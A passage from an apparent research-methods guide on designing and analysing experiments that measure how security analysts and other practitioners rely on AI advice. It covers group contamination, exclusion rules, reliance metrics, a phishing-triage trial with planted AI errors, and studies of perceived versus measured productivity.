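A student in the AI group may tell a friend in the control group that the GitHub threat is false. The friend then benefits from AI without breaking any rule about using it. Paskov and colleagues call this a spillover, and their interviewees suggest keeping the groups apart by scheduling them at different times or recruiting from different places. If both groups judge the same cases, it is safer to run them at the same time in separate rooms, because a group that goes first can pass on the answers.

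For a study that lasts weeks, researchers can assign each whole class or team to one condition, so that friends are mostly in the same group. This requires many classes, because with only two, any difference between the groups could come from the teacher.

### Supervision and its costs

| Method | What it misses | Cost to privacy | Cost to realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised room | Conversations before the session | Low | High: people work differently when someone is watching |
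| Managed computer with AI sites blocked | A phone or second computer | Low if the researchers own it | Moderate: people lose their own tools |
| Screen recording | A phone or second computer | High: it may capture messages, passwords or client data | Moderate: people may avoid looking things up |
| Honest questioning afterwards | Anyone who lies or forgets | Low | None |

A supervised room with managed computers is the best arrangement for students, who are usually on campus. Supervision also changes behaviour. When Xu and Malkin ran an in-person pilot with 88 students, they did not see habits that were common among their online participants, such as visiting other websites during the survey. The groups with and without AI need the same supervision, or the study will partly measure the effect of being watched.

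Practitioners working remotely are harder to supervise. Xu and Malkin regard compulsory screen recording as a last resort, and an employer may forbid it. A compromise is to run the study on a remote computer that participants reach through their browser, and to record only that computer's screen. This keeps clients' data out of the recording, but it also means the recording will miss a chatbot open in another window on the participant's own computer.

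Asking participants not to use AI is free. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific and had participants promise to comply, suspected AI use fell from four people in 50 to none, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The request also stopped some AI agents from completing the survey. In February 2026, the Claude and Gemini browser agents each refused in all 30 attempts, while Perplexity's completed the survey in seven of 30.

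Blocking copy and paste was less successful. On MTurk, suspected AI use was 84% without the block and at least 27.5% with it, though Xu and Malkin had to identify it differently with the block because their usual method relied on pasting. With the block, 29% of responses were irrelevant or uninformative, such as just "yes" to an open question. About another 14% had no record of typing, perhaps because people had disabled the page's scripts.

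Logging is less intrusive than blocking, but the records are easy to misread. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question, but some may only have been rearranging their own text. Leaving the survey page is also a poor signal. Frequent switching correctly predicted whether AI use was suspected for 80% of Xu and Malkin's participants, but assuming it was suspected for none of them would have been correct for 77%. In threat validation, where participants answer by clicking, someone who cheats may never paste anything into the page.

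Asking participants whether they used undeclared AI works best once their payment or course credit is certain. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest an "amnesty", in which people can admit breaking the rules without penalty. Some people will still not admit it. Xu and Malkin promised that the answer would not affect pay, yet none of the five people they suspected on Prolific admitted using AI. Researchers should ask how many cases participants used AI for and which tool they used. They should ask the AI group too, since some of them may have used a better chatbot than the one the study provided.

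A bonus for correct answers discourages rushing, but it also gives the control group a reason to use AI secretly. If the researchers can't supervise the session, a flat payment is safer.

### Deciding whom to leave out

Excluding anyone after random assignment risks making the groups less comparable. The risk is greatest when the AI affects who fails the check. If people in the AI group can paste an attention check into their chatbot, careless people will pass in that group and fail in the control group. Excluding those who fail then removes careless people only from the control group.

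Dropping low scorers, as Bono did in the phishing trial, is especially risky because the score is the outcome being measured. Suppose each group has five people, and the researchers drop anyone who scores below 55% because they assume that person can't have been trying. In the table, the first AI group's tool helps only the two weakest people. The second group's tool helps some people and harms others, with no effect on average.

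| | Control group | AI helps the weakest | AI has no average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores (%) | 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 | 55, 65, 60, 70, 80 | 30, 40, 60, 80, 90 |
| Average, everyone included | 60 | 66 | 60 |
| Average, low scorers dropped | 70 | 66 | 77 |
| Apparent effect, everyone included | | +6 | 0 |
| Apparent effect, low scorers dropped | | −4 | +7 |

The same rule made a real benefit look like a harm and made a benefit appear where there was none, even though the researchers applied it identically to both groups.

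Choosing exclusion rules after seeing the results is also a problem, because four possible reasons to exclude someone give 16 combinations of rules, and one of them may well produce the hoped-for result. The guidelines therefore call for exclusion rules in the registered plan, with an example of each violation, and for someone who doesn't know which group a participant was in to review doubtful cases. The rules should be specific, such as "fails both attention questions before assignment" rather than "shows low effort".

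The published report should state how many people were excluded from each group and why, and give the result with and without them. If the two results differ, the one that includes everyone deserves more weight because it preserves the comparison that random assignment created. People who clicked at random may distort that result, usually by making the effect look smaller, but selective exclusion can bias it in either direction.

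Running the checks before assignment avoids most of these difficulties. Attention, understanding and competence can all be tested at that point, when nobody has the AI and group assignment cannot affect who fails. A study that needs a minimum level of skill should apply the threshold to that earlier test and keep everyone who passes, however badly they do on the cases. Compliance can only be checked once the study is under way.

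## Measuring how people respond to right and wrong advice

Two people can reach the same accuracy with an AI in different ways. Suppose each judges 20 threats, and the model's advice is right on 16. One person copies every answer, while the other checks the advice and rejects three of the four wrong answers, but also three of the right ones.

| | Copies everything | Checks the advice |
|---|---|---|
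| Right advice accepted | 16 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected accuracy with a model that is right 50% of the time | 50% | 78% |
| Expected accuracy with a model that is right 95% of the time | 95% | 81% |

A security team can't tell from average accuracy whether its users judge the AI's advice or just copy it. Users who copy everything will do well with a very reliable model and very badly with a poor one.

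Two rates distinguish these users. The acceptance rate is the share of right advice that the person's final answer agrees with (81% for the person who checks). The rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the final answer goes against (75%). For yes/no judgements:

accuracy = share of advice that is right × acceptance rate + share that is wrong × rejection rate

The last two rows of the table come from this formula, assuming that people would treat a better or worse model's advice in the same way. That assumption is doubtful if people can tell how good the model is.

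A low rejection rate may be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard evidence against them. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, researchers first described this bias in aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite having contrary information, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them. A chatbot that calls a phishing email harmless could cause either. The analyst may notice a suspicious link and defer to the chatbot anyway, or may never look at the link. Both errors lead to the same final answer, so researchers who want to tell them apart have to log which files each person opened.

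### With a first answer from the participant

Acceptance and rejection rates measure agreement, not influence. Someone who ignores the AI and is right 70% of the time will, on average, agree with 70% of the right advice and disagree with 70% of the wrong advice. To measure influence directly, researchers can ask people for an answer before and after showing them the advice.

The table gives invented results for 200 judgements collected this way.

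| First answer | Advice | Judgements | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | 108 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 30 |
| Right | Wrong | 25 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 1 |

The acceptance rate is 138 out of 160, or 86%, but in most of those cases people already had the right answer. As von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, point out, nobody can infer reliance from a case where the first answer and the advice agree. The informative cases are the 75 in the middle rows, and researchers usually calculate two rates from them:

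relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers followed by right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers followed by wrong advice

In this example both are 60% (30 of 50 and 15 of 25), so people switched to right advice 60% of the time and to wrong advice 40% of the time. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the first rate by the second, which gives 1.5. A value of 1 would mean people were equally likely to switch whether the advice was right or wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses a simpler measure, the switch fraction, which is the share of all disagreements that end with the person adopting the AI's answer. Here it is 53%, which shows how often people deferred to the AI but not whether they were right to.

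In their phishing and intrusion experiments, Tariq and colleagues found that people accepted a model's advice more readily when it seemed confident, whether or not it was right. Confident wording may therefore raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance.

Most of what researchers know about these rates comes from studies of novices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI at the right times. Twenty used novices, and 20 asked participants for an answer before and after the advice. Thirteen reported how often people followed wrong advice, but only eight reported how often they neglected right advice. A study that reports only the first rate will make a tool look dangerous even if people ignore most of its right advice.

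Comparing these rates between novices and experts can be misleading, because each person's first answers determine which cases count. An expert's few wrong first answers will mostly be on the hardest cases, where right advice may be hard to recognise. An expert could therefore have a lower relative AI reliance than a novice and still judge advice better on any given case.

### Without a first answer

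If a study has no first answers, because the tool shows its verdict straight away, the control group can stand in for them. Researchers compare the two groups on the same cases, separately for right and wrong advice:

share corrected = (AI group's accuracy − control group's accuracy) ÷ control group's error rate, on cases with right advice

share misled = (control group's accuracy − AI group's accuracy) ÷ control group's accuracy, on cases with wrong advice

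If the 200 first answers in the example had come from a control group instead, the estimated share corrected would be 56% and the estimated share misled 36%, compared with true figures of 60% and 40%. The estimates are slightly low because three people moved away from the advice, offsetting some of the movement towards it.

This method describes groups and can't identify which individuals are easily misled. It also needs an AI group and a control group that differ only in whether they see the advice, and the most important trial in this field doesn't quite meet that condition.

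### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono tested the Phishing Triage Agent, a Microsoft product that sorts emails reported by employees as suspicious. It labels each email malicious or not malicious and gives a short explanation. Bono works for Microsoft, and Microsoft staff had reported the 93 emails in the test. Expert graders and security researchers decided that 11 were malicious and 82 were not.

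The agent was right on all 93, so Bono had to plant errors to measure how people respond to its mistakes. For ten malicious emails, he prepared a version with the verdict changed to "not malicious" and an explanation taken from a similar harmless email. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, received the explanation written for a genuine one. He did the reverse for five harmless emails and checked that no detail in a false explanation obviously conflicted with the email.

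Each of the 167 analysts judged 25 emails: four malicious and 19 harmless ones with right verdicts, plus one planted error of each kind. Chance assigned them to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and no mention of AI.
- The AI group (56 people), which Bono calls "Aware", saw the agent's verdicts and explanations. The five emails with a "malicious" verdict came first.
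- The blind group (59 people) had the same order as the AI group, but nobody told them about the agent or the reason for the order.

Bono also told the AI group that "malicious" verdicts were about 80% correct and "not malicious" verdicts about 95% correct. These rates matched the verdicts they saw, where four out of five "malicious" verdicts and 19 out of 20 "not malicious" verdicts were right. Everyone scored four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email. People who made an honest effort earned $35 to $85, depending on how they ranked on speed and accuracy combined.

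The table restates Bono's results as the share of right answers. The last column, calculated from them, gives the share corrected or misled.

| Emails (number per analyst) | Control group | AI group | p-value | Effect of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, right verdict (4) | 82% | 88% | 0.37 | 33% corrected |
| Harmless, right verdict (19) | 65% | 86% | 0.009 | 60% corrected |
| Harmless, planted "malicious" verdict (1) | 52% | 46% | 0.57 | 12% misled |
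| Malicious, planted "not malicious" verdict (1) | 83% | 54% | 0.001 | 35% misled |

These figures imply that accuracy over the whole queue rose from about 68% to 83%, even though it fell sharply on the emails where the agent called an attack harmless. An analyst who copied every verdict, including the planted errors, would have scored 92%.

The agent's "not malicious" verdicts influenced analysts much more than its "malicious" ones, whether right or wrong. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the "malicious" verdicts, but the evidence is weak because each analyst saw only one planted false alarm. The 95% interval for the difference, estimated from the p-value, runs from about 15 percentage points fewer false alarms to 27 points more.

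#### The missing comparison

The AI group saw the AI's verdicts, which the control group did not, but it also saw the emails in a different order. Its members reached the planted email, a malicious one that the AI wrongly labelled "not malicious", somewhere in a run of 19 harmless ones. People who have just judged a dozen harmless emails may expect another, even without an AI, so the order could explain some of the 29-point increase in misses.

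The same problem affects the finding that the AI group spent 53% more time on each malicious email. Most of those emails were among the first five in the queue, when people were still getting used to the task. Bono interprets the extra time as a sign that analysts used the agent to direct their attention, but slow starts might explain part of it. Over the whole queue, the AI group took about 50 minutes and the control group 57, a difference that could easily be chance. (Bono's table gives these times in seconds, but nobody could judge 25 emails in under a minute.)

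The blind group's results could settle both questions, because that group had the same order as the AI group but no verdicts. Bono uses its answers to divide up the productivity gain, but his tables of accuracy and time compare only the AI group with the control group. Publishing the blind group's rates for the four kinds of email would make this a much better test of automation bias.

Bono also removed 13 people who scored below 40%, three from the AI group, four from the control group and six from the blind group. He reports that removing them did not change the qualitative results. If the 40% refers to the share of emails judged correctly, the rule would remove an analyst who flagged nearly everything as malicious. Excluding people by their scores can also bias the result, as shown earlier.

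### Better judgement or a shorter queue

Bono's headline results are that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute and raised their F1 score by 77%. Both figures assume a "resolve-benign" workflow, in which software closes every email that the agent labels harmless and analysts see only the rest. The AI group did not work this way with its 25 emails. Bono calculated the figures by combining the analysts' answers on emails the agent had labelled malicious with the agent's own verdicts on the others.

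Bono attributes 83% of the productivity gain to the shorter queue and 17% to analysts seeing the agent's verdicts and explanations. About one in eight or nine of the original emails was malicious, so an analyst working through all of them has to open eight or nine to find one attack. Once the harmless emails are removed, every email the analyst opens is an attack. When Bono varies the agent's accuracy and the base rate, the shorter queue still accounts for 78% to 87% of the gain, but the gain can fall to about threefold.

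| | Control group | Analysts with the agent, original emails | Analysts with the agent, accuracy reduced to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| F1 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

Precision in the middle column had to be perfect because the agent raised no false alarms on the original emails. Every email left in the shortened queue was malicious, so the analysts could not raise a false alarm either. They could only err by calling an attack harmless, which they did 12% of the time. On those emails, the agent alone would have had an F1 of 1.00, compared with 0.93 for the agent and analysts together. With the agent's precision and recall both reduced to 80%, its F1 alone would have been 0.80, compared with 0.77 with the analysts. The analysts corrected some of its false alarms, but also dismissed some attacks that it had correctly flagged.

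The trial therefore gives good evidence that the agent helps by sorting emails, but much weaker evidence that its advice improves analysts' judgement. A company may care only about the combined result, and sorting is a good reason to buy a product. But the gain would depend much more on how accurately the agent sorts that company's emails than on how its analysts respond to advice.

Bono also concludes that the productivity gain came without a loss of protection, because recall with the less accurate agent did not differ significantly from recall in the control group. After adjustment for experience, recall was four points lower with the agent than in the control group. The p-value of 0.497 implies a 95% interval from about 16 points lower to 8 points higher. Bono's research question gave three points either way as an example of an acceptable change, and these data are far from showing that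 recall stayed within that range.

#### Should anyone check the harmless pile?

The AI group caught 54% of the attacks planted among emails the agent had called harmless, although Bono argues that analysts gain little by reviewing such emails because they mostly agree with the agent. Under the resolve-benign workflow, nobody would catch any of these attacks. Reviewing the 20 emails took about 36 minutes, or 67 minutes for each attack caught. If 12% of reported emails were malicious and the agent caught 80% of those, attacks would be rarer among the emails it called harmless, and analysts would need about two hours to catch each one.

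Spending an hour or two may be worthwhile if it stops an attack that could let someone into the company. A team could also have analysts check a random sample without seeing the verdicts. The control group, which also worked without the verdicts, caught 83% of the same emails but raised many more false alarms.

### Weighing false alarms against misses

A team that does review everything has to decide whether to show analysts the verdicts. On average, the AI group raised about 4 fewer false alarms per queue (19 × 0.21) on harmless emails with a right verdict, but missed 0.29 more attacks because of the planted "not malicious" verdict. Showing the verdicts therefore does more harm than good if one missed attack is worse than about 14 false alarms (4 ÷ 0.29).

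The trial's scoring counted a missed phishing email as four times as bad as a false alarm, and by that standard the verdicts were clearly worth showing. A security team that considers a miss 100 times as bad would conclude the opposite. The break-even ratio also depends on the mix of emails. If 12% of emails were malicious and the agent had 80% precision and recall, the ratio would be about 26.

This calculation ignores the two differences that were not statistically significant, and including them changes the answer a great deal. The AI group recognised the four malicious emails with a right verdict 6 percentage points more often, which would prevent 0.24 misses per queue and offset most of the 0.29 added misses. The net result would be 3.9 fewer false alarms and 0.05 more misses per queue, which would put the break-even ratio at about 80.

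That figure is far too uncertain to use. Allowing for chance in both effects on malicious emails, the AI group could have missed anywhere from about 0.5 fewer to 0.6 more per queue. Bono's data show convincingly that the verdicts reduced false alarms and that false reassurance caused misses, but they don't show whether analysts with the verdicts missed more attacks overall.

### Advice labelled as human or AI

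People may also respond to who seems to be giving the advice. Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, tested this with 57 master's students from two universities. After three hours of lectures and some practice, each student read eight shortened reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. The students had to decide whether the likelihood that attackers would exploit a vulnerability was medium or high.

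Each report came with a recommendation from one of two fictitious advisers, either "A. Milliband", described as a human analyst with over 15 years of experience, or "HackHunter", described as an established algorithm with high accuracy scores. Half the recommendations were the Centre's own, and the rest were the opposite. The researchers varied the combinations of adviser and recommendation, and their order, between 12 groups, so different students saw the same report with different advisers and recommendations.

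| | Odds of disagreeing with the recommendation | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as AI, compared with human | 1.9 times as high | 1.3 to 2.8 | 0.001 |
| Wrong, compared with right | 1.4 times as high | 1.0 to 2.1 | 0.071 |
| Student with some security experience, compared with none | 0.5 times as high | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.003 |

The label had a clearer effect than the correctness of the recommendation. Students with security experience agreed with recommendations more often, and van Gerwen and colleagues found no sign that this depended on whether the recommendation was right.

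This doesn't contradict Bono's finding that analysts defer to an AI. The students disagreed with the AI more than with a human expert, but there was no group without recommendations, so they may still have followed both too readily. Without such a group, the weak effect of wrong advice is also hard to interpret. Students may have deferred to recommendations they could have seen were wrong, or they may just have been unable to tell medium from high. The labels also differed in more than whether they named a human or an AI, since one mentioned years of experience and the other accuracy.

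### A study with no record of wrong advice

*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (subtitled "Friend or Foe in the Human Decision Loop?") shows why researchers need to know which AI advice was wrong before they can claim automation bias. Two focus groups of master's students answered questions modelled on a professional security exam, eleven students without AI and ten with any language model they liked. The groups differed most on a harmless email, which 18% of the students without AI and 88% of those who could use it recognised as harmless.

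Those percentages fit two out of 11 and seven out of eight, so some of the ten may not have answered. The paper describes convenience and purposive samples, with no random assignment, and the group with a model averaged more than four years younger. Still, both this result and Bono's suggest that a model can help people clear harmless emails. Although ChatGPT-3.5 had the opposite effect on false alarms in Mbaka and Tuma's pilot, researchers shouldn't assume that AI advice always makes people more suspicious.

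The paper also concludes that language models can increase automation bias, especially in less resilient people. But the study planted no errors in the models' advice and doesn't report how often that advice was wrong. On one hard question, several students with a model chose the wrong defence. They may have followed bad advice, misunderstood good advice or not asked the model.

The evidence on resilience is no stronger. Resilience scores can range from 6 to 30, but their standard deviation was only 0.88 in the group with a model. The reported correlation of 0.86 between resilience and accuracy therefore depends on differences of about a point among ten people.

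### Planting errors fairly

Researchers need to plant errors when a model makes too few mistakes on the study's cases, as the agent did in Bono's trial. If the model makes enough mistakes, its own errors are better, because they fall on cases that are hard for the model and may also be hard for people. Bono's control group caught 83% of the emails chosen for planted "not malicious" verdicts, about the same share as for the other malicious emails. More of the analysts might also have missed an attack that the agent really missed, with or without its advice. Researchers can look for the model's own errors by running it many times or trying it on a larger pool of cases.

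A planted error is fair if a competent person could discover it from the materials. In the GitHub threat described earlier, for example, falsely advising that an outsider can change the code would be fair if the system description lists who has write access. Citing an invented GitHub setting would be unfair if participants can't open the documentation. False explanations should be as fluent and detailed as true ones, or participants will learn to spot errors by their style.

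The AI's errors should also include both false alarms and missed problems. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose illnesses with two AI systems, one of them trained on data with too many cases of dengue fever. People were worse at judging when to rely on that system, while with the balanced one they improved over time. A security study in which every error is a false alarm may likewise teach people to distrust the AI's warnings, and it would not measure how they respond when the AI misses a problem.

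#### How many errors?

The share of wrong advice varies widely between studies. Bono planted two errors in 25 emails (8%), while van Gerwen and colleagues made half of their recommendations wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The review warns against applying these numbers directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

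An error rate close to the real tool's is the safest choice for a study of working conditions. Each person then sees few errors, but researchers can compensate by recruiting more people and planting different errors for each of them. A higher rate is acceptable for comparing two ways of presenting advice, as long as nobody quotes the AI group's average accuracy as the uplift to expect at work, because that average depends on how many errors the researchers planted. The rates at which people accept right advice and reject wrong advice are more useful, because readers can put them into the accuracy formula with the real tool's error rate.

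Whether participants learn the right answers during the study matters at least as much as how many errors the assistant makes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five science, logic and probability questions with a chatbot. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned to distrust the chatbot that was always wrong. An analyst who wrongly dismisses a phishing email may not discover the mistake for weeks, if ever. A study of that work should therefore withhold feedback until the end, while a study of training should provide it as participants go.

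Any accuracy figure given to participants should match the accuracy of the advice they will see, as Bono's did. A study that tells people a tool is 95% correct and then makes half its advice wrong measures how they respond to a false claim. If the real product warns that it can make mistakes, the study should show the same warning in the same place.

#### Consent and debriefing

Participants can agree to a study with planted errors without knowing where the errors are. Jones and colleagues told people in the consent form that the study involved some deception and that they would get a full explanation afterwards. Researchers running a security study could say in the form that some information may be inaccurate and that they will correct it at the end. Both groups should read the same form, since a warning given only to the AI group could make its members more careful.

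The debriefing should show each person the specific advice that was wrong, the right answer and the evidence that confirms it. Telling analysts only that "some advice was incorrect" could leave them believing that a certain kind of fake login page is safe. Before revealing the errors, researchers should ask participants whether they suspected that some advice was deliberately wrong, because people looking for planted errors may have rejected more advice than they would at work. Van Gerwen and colleagues let their students analyse the anonymised data for their own reports, which suits a course on research methods.

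If participants know each other, researchers have to delay the explanation until everyone has finished. Anyone who leaves before the debriefing should get the corrections by email. Researchers should never plant errors in a live queue, where a participant who trusts the advice could let a real attack through.

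## Asking participants whether the AI helped

Perceived usefulness, meaning how much participants say the AI helped, is poor evidence of whether it improved their decisions. A participant who followed a planted error may still leave the study believing the AI helped a great deal, because they saw no sign during the session that the advice was wrong and never learned how they would have judged the same case alone.

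Participants can report more reliably on what the tool was like to use than on whether it improved their judgement. They can say where it annoyed them, how hard they had to concentrate and whether they want to use it again. An organisation needs to know this too, because a tool that improves decisions does little good if analysts stop using it.

### Programmers who felt faster

The clearest evidence that participants can misjudge whether AI helped them comes from programming. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an AI evaluation organisation, randomly allowed or banned AI on 246 tasks. The 16 participants were experienced programmers working on software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had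 cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

Bad wording doesn't explain the mistake, because the exit survey asked how much AI had decreased or increased the time tasks took and specified that 2 meant twice as fast, 0.5 twice as slow and 1 no change. Memory may have played a part, since the exit interviews took place between one day and about six weeks after the last task.

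The same programmers judged the length of individual tasks fairly well. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. On tasks with screen recordings, the times they reported implied a 24% slowdown with AI, and the recordings implied 25%. They could report how long a task took but couldn't reliably tell how long it would have taken without the AI. A security study can therefore ask analysts how long a case took, but it should estimate the AI's effect by comparing cases randomly assigned to be worked with or without it.

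After the study, 69% of the programmers kept using Cursor, the AI code editor most of them had used. Some said that working with AI took less effort, while others noticed no difference. Becker and colleagues asked them to rate their effort from 1 to 5 after every task, with or without AI. This is a good method to copy because it lets researchers compare the two conditions.

### What the follow-up changed

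METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and reported on 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable, largely because participants' beliefs about AI had started to distort the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of them said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. Other programmers declined to take part, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. The missing people and tasks were the ones AI was expected to help most, so METR thinks the true saving is probably larger. Time had also become harder to measure, because some programmers worked on something else while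 an AI agent was running.

The 19% slowdown is no longer a reliable estimate of the effect of current tools. The first study's finding that participants' beliefs differed from the measured effect still holds, but it comes from 16 people using tools from early 2025.

The programmers' expectations were still somewhat informative. The blogger TFD (2026) estimated in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. People may be able to tell where AI helps most even if they misjudge how much. Researchers can ask participants before the study which kinds of case they expect the AI to help with, and then test whether it does.

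People's answers also depend on whether they are asked about speed or value. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The median answer for speed was three times as fast, while the medians for three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times as much. METR had expected this gap, because people use AI for extra tasks that have become quick but aren't worth much. For example, an analyst who uses a chatbot to write a full page about every closed alert may produce reports much faster, but perhaps nobody needs them.

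Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded to its survey, and METR says that only the 2025 trial has compared beliefs with measured effects for the same people and the same outcome. METR suggests that future surveys prioritise managers or productivity researchers over individual staff. Managers may be better judges of value, but they are no better than the analyst at telling whether a dismissed alert was really an attack.

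### Confidence in insecure code

An influential 2022 study by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, found a similar gap in security. The researchers gave 47 people, mostly students, five short programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to work with Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and 14 to work without it. On a database task, 12 of the 33 wrote code that would let an attacker insert their own commands, compared with one of the 14. Yet on every task, the AI group on average rated its answers as more secure than the control group rated its own.

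The evidence is weaker than the paper's reputation suggests. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for experience and corrected for testing five tasks, the AI's effect on security was not significant on any task. Across all five tasks, the p-value was 0.056. Some comparisons of confidence also rest on very few people. On an encryption task, participants who gave insecure answers rated those answers' security at 3.5 on average with AI and 2.0 without, but only two people in the control group had given an insecure answer.

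Other studies disagree about the effect on security. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 58 students, in which Codex increased critical flaws by no more than 10%. In another, with 25 students and professionals, GitHub's Copilot improved security, but only on the more complex problem. In the paper's own study, 44 professional developers did one security task with Copilot, running on GPT-4o, and another without it. Copilot helped them write working code, but did not make it significantly more secure.

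Mousavi and colleagues also asked developers after each task whether they believed they had solved it securely. Many developers who wrote insecure code believed it was secure, even though the researchers had told everyone that security would be assessed. This confirms that people are poor judges of their own security work, but it doesn't show that AI makes them more confident.

Experience may not protect against this. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), a study of Google's Gemini, found that participants who reported earlier security experience tended to write less secure code. The paper suggests overconfidence as a possible reason. To test that, researchers would need a measure of confidence they can check against the answers.

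### Scoring confidence case by case

After each case, participants give their answer and state how likely it is to be correct, from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Someone who thinks a threat is 10% likely to be real has in effect answered "not real" with 90% confidence. Researchers can then compare these percentages with how often the answers are right. They couldn't do this with a rating such as "fairly secure", because nobody has defined how often such an answer should be right.

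People are well calibrated if their answers are right as often as they expect. In these invented results, each group gave 100 answers.

| Stated confidence | Control group: right answers | AI group: right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 of 40 | 5 of 10 |
| 80% | 30 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| 95% | 18 of 20 | 39 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 72% | 72% |
| Average confidence | 75% | 85.5% |
| Overconfidence | 3 points | 13.5 points |
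| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The AI made people more confident without making them more accurate. The Brier score (lower is better) barely changes as a result, so researchers should report overconfidence separately. Overconfidence could do considerable harm in practice. If a team has a senior colleague review every answer below 90% confidence, two wrong answers go unreviewed without the AI and 11 with it.

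Researchers should check calibration and also compare average confidence on right and wrong answers. Someone who claimed 72% confidence on every case would be perfectly calibrated here, but nobody could tell which of their answers to recheck. In the example, the control group was about 7 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, and the AI group only about 4.

These scores are useful for comparing groups, but not for judging individuals. One person's accuracy over 20 cases has a standard error of about 10 points, so a participant who seems overconfident may just have been unlucky.

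### Preferences between two summaries

Some security work has no single right answer to score. After an incident, for example, analysts write a short summary for colleagues, auditors and lawyers. Two summaries can both be accurate, but one may leave out what a lawyer needs or surround it with unnecessary detail. Asking experts which summary they prefer measures how well each one balances completeness, length and clarity, which a count of errors would miss.

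Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, ran a study with 18 Google analysts and 50 real incidents. In the first part, 15 analysts read incident records and, for each one, compared two summaries labelled A and B, in random order. One was the original, written by an analyst in 2022 or 2023, and the other came from Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The analysts preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%).

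Participants also had to explain each choice between the AI and human summaries. They found factual errors in the AI summary in 42% of comparisons and missing details in 35%, but in 41% they said it was more complete than the human one. An overall preference would have hidden both the errors and the strengths. A preference also doesn't show how serious an error is, since a reader may prefer a clear summary that a lawyer would reject for one false statement.

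In the second part, analysts wrote some summaries from scratch and others by editing an AI draft. They found editing easier for 36 of 75 drafts and harder for 13. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When Kramer and colleagues asked 13 of the analysts which method gave better summaries, five chose editing AI drafts, five chose writing from scratch and three saw no difference.

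Two analysts who had not taken part then compared the 75 edited drafts with the original summaries. They preferred the edited drafts in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and the originals in 17, and rated the rest about equal. Those who edited the drafts seemed to underrate the result, the opposite of what happened with METR's programmers.

That 77% probably overstates what the AI contributed. Analysts wrote the originals during ordinary work, perhaps with other incidents waiting, while the edited drafts came from an experiment in which writing a good summary was the whole task. The experiment also produced 67 summaries written from scratch under the same conditions, and comparing the edited drafts with those would have isolated the AI's effect much better.

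### What practitioners praise and complain about

Researchers who write a questionnaire from their own expectations may ask only about speed and accuracy and miss practitioners' other concerns. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 892 posts about language models from three security forums on Reddit and sorted the opinions by topic.

| Topic | Favourable | Unfavourable |
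|---|---|---|
| What the tools can do | 174 | 97 |
| Speed and workload | 54 | 10 |
| Reliability | 3 | 55 |
| Security and privacy | 6 | 46 |
| Working without supervision | 6 | 41 |
| Cost | 5 | 30 |

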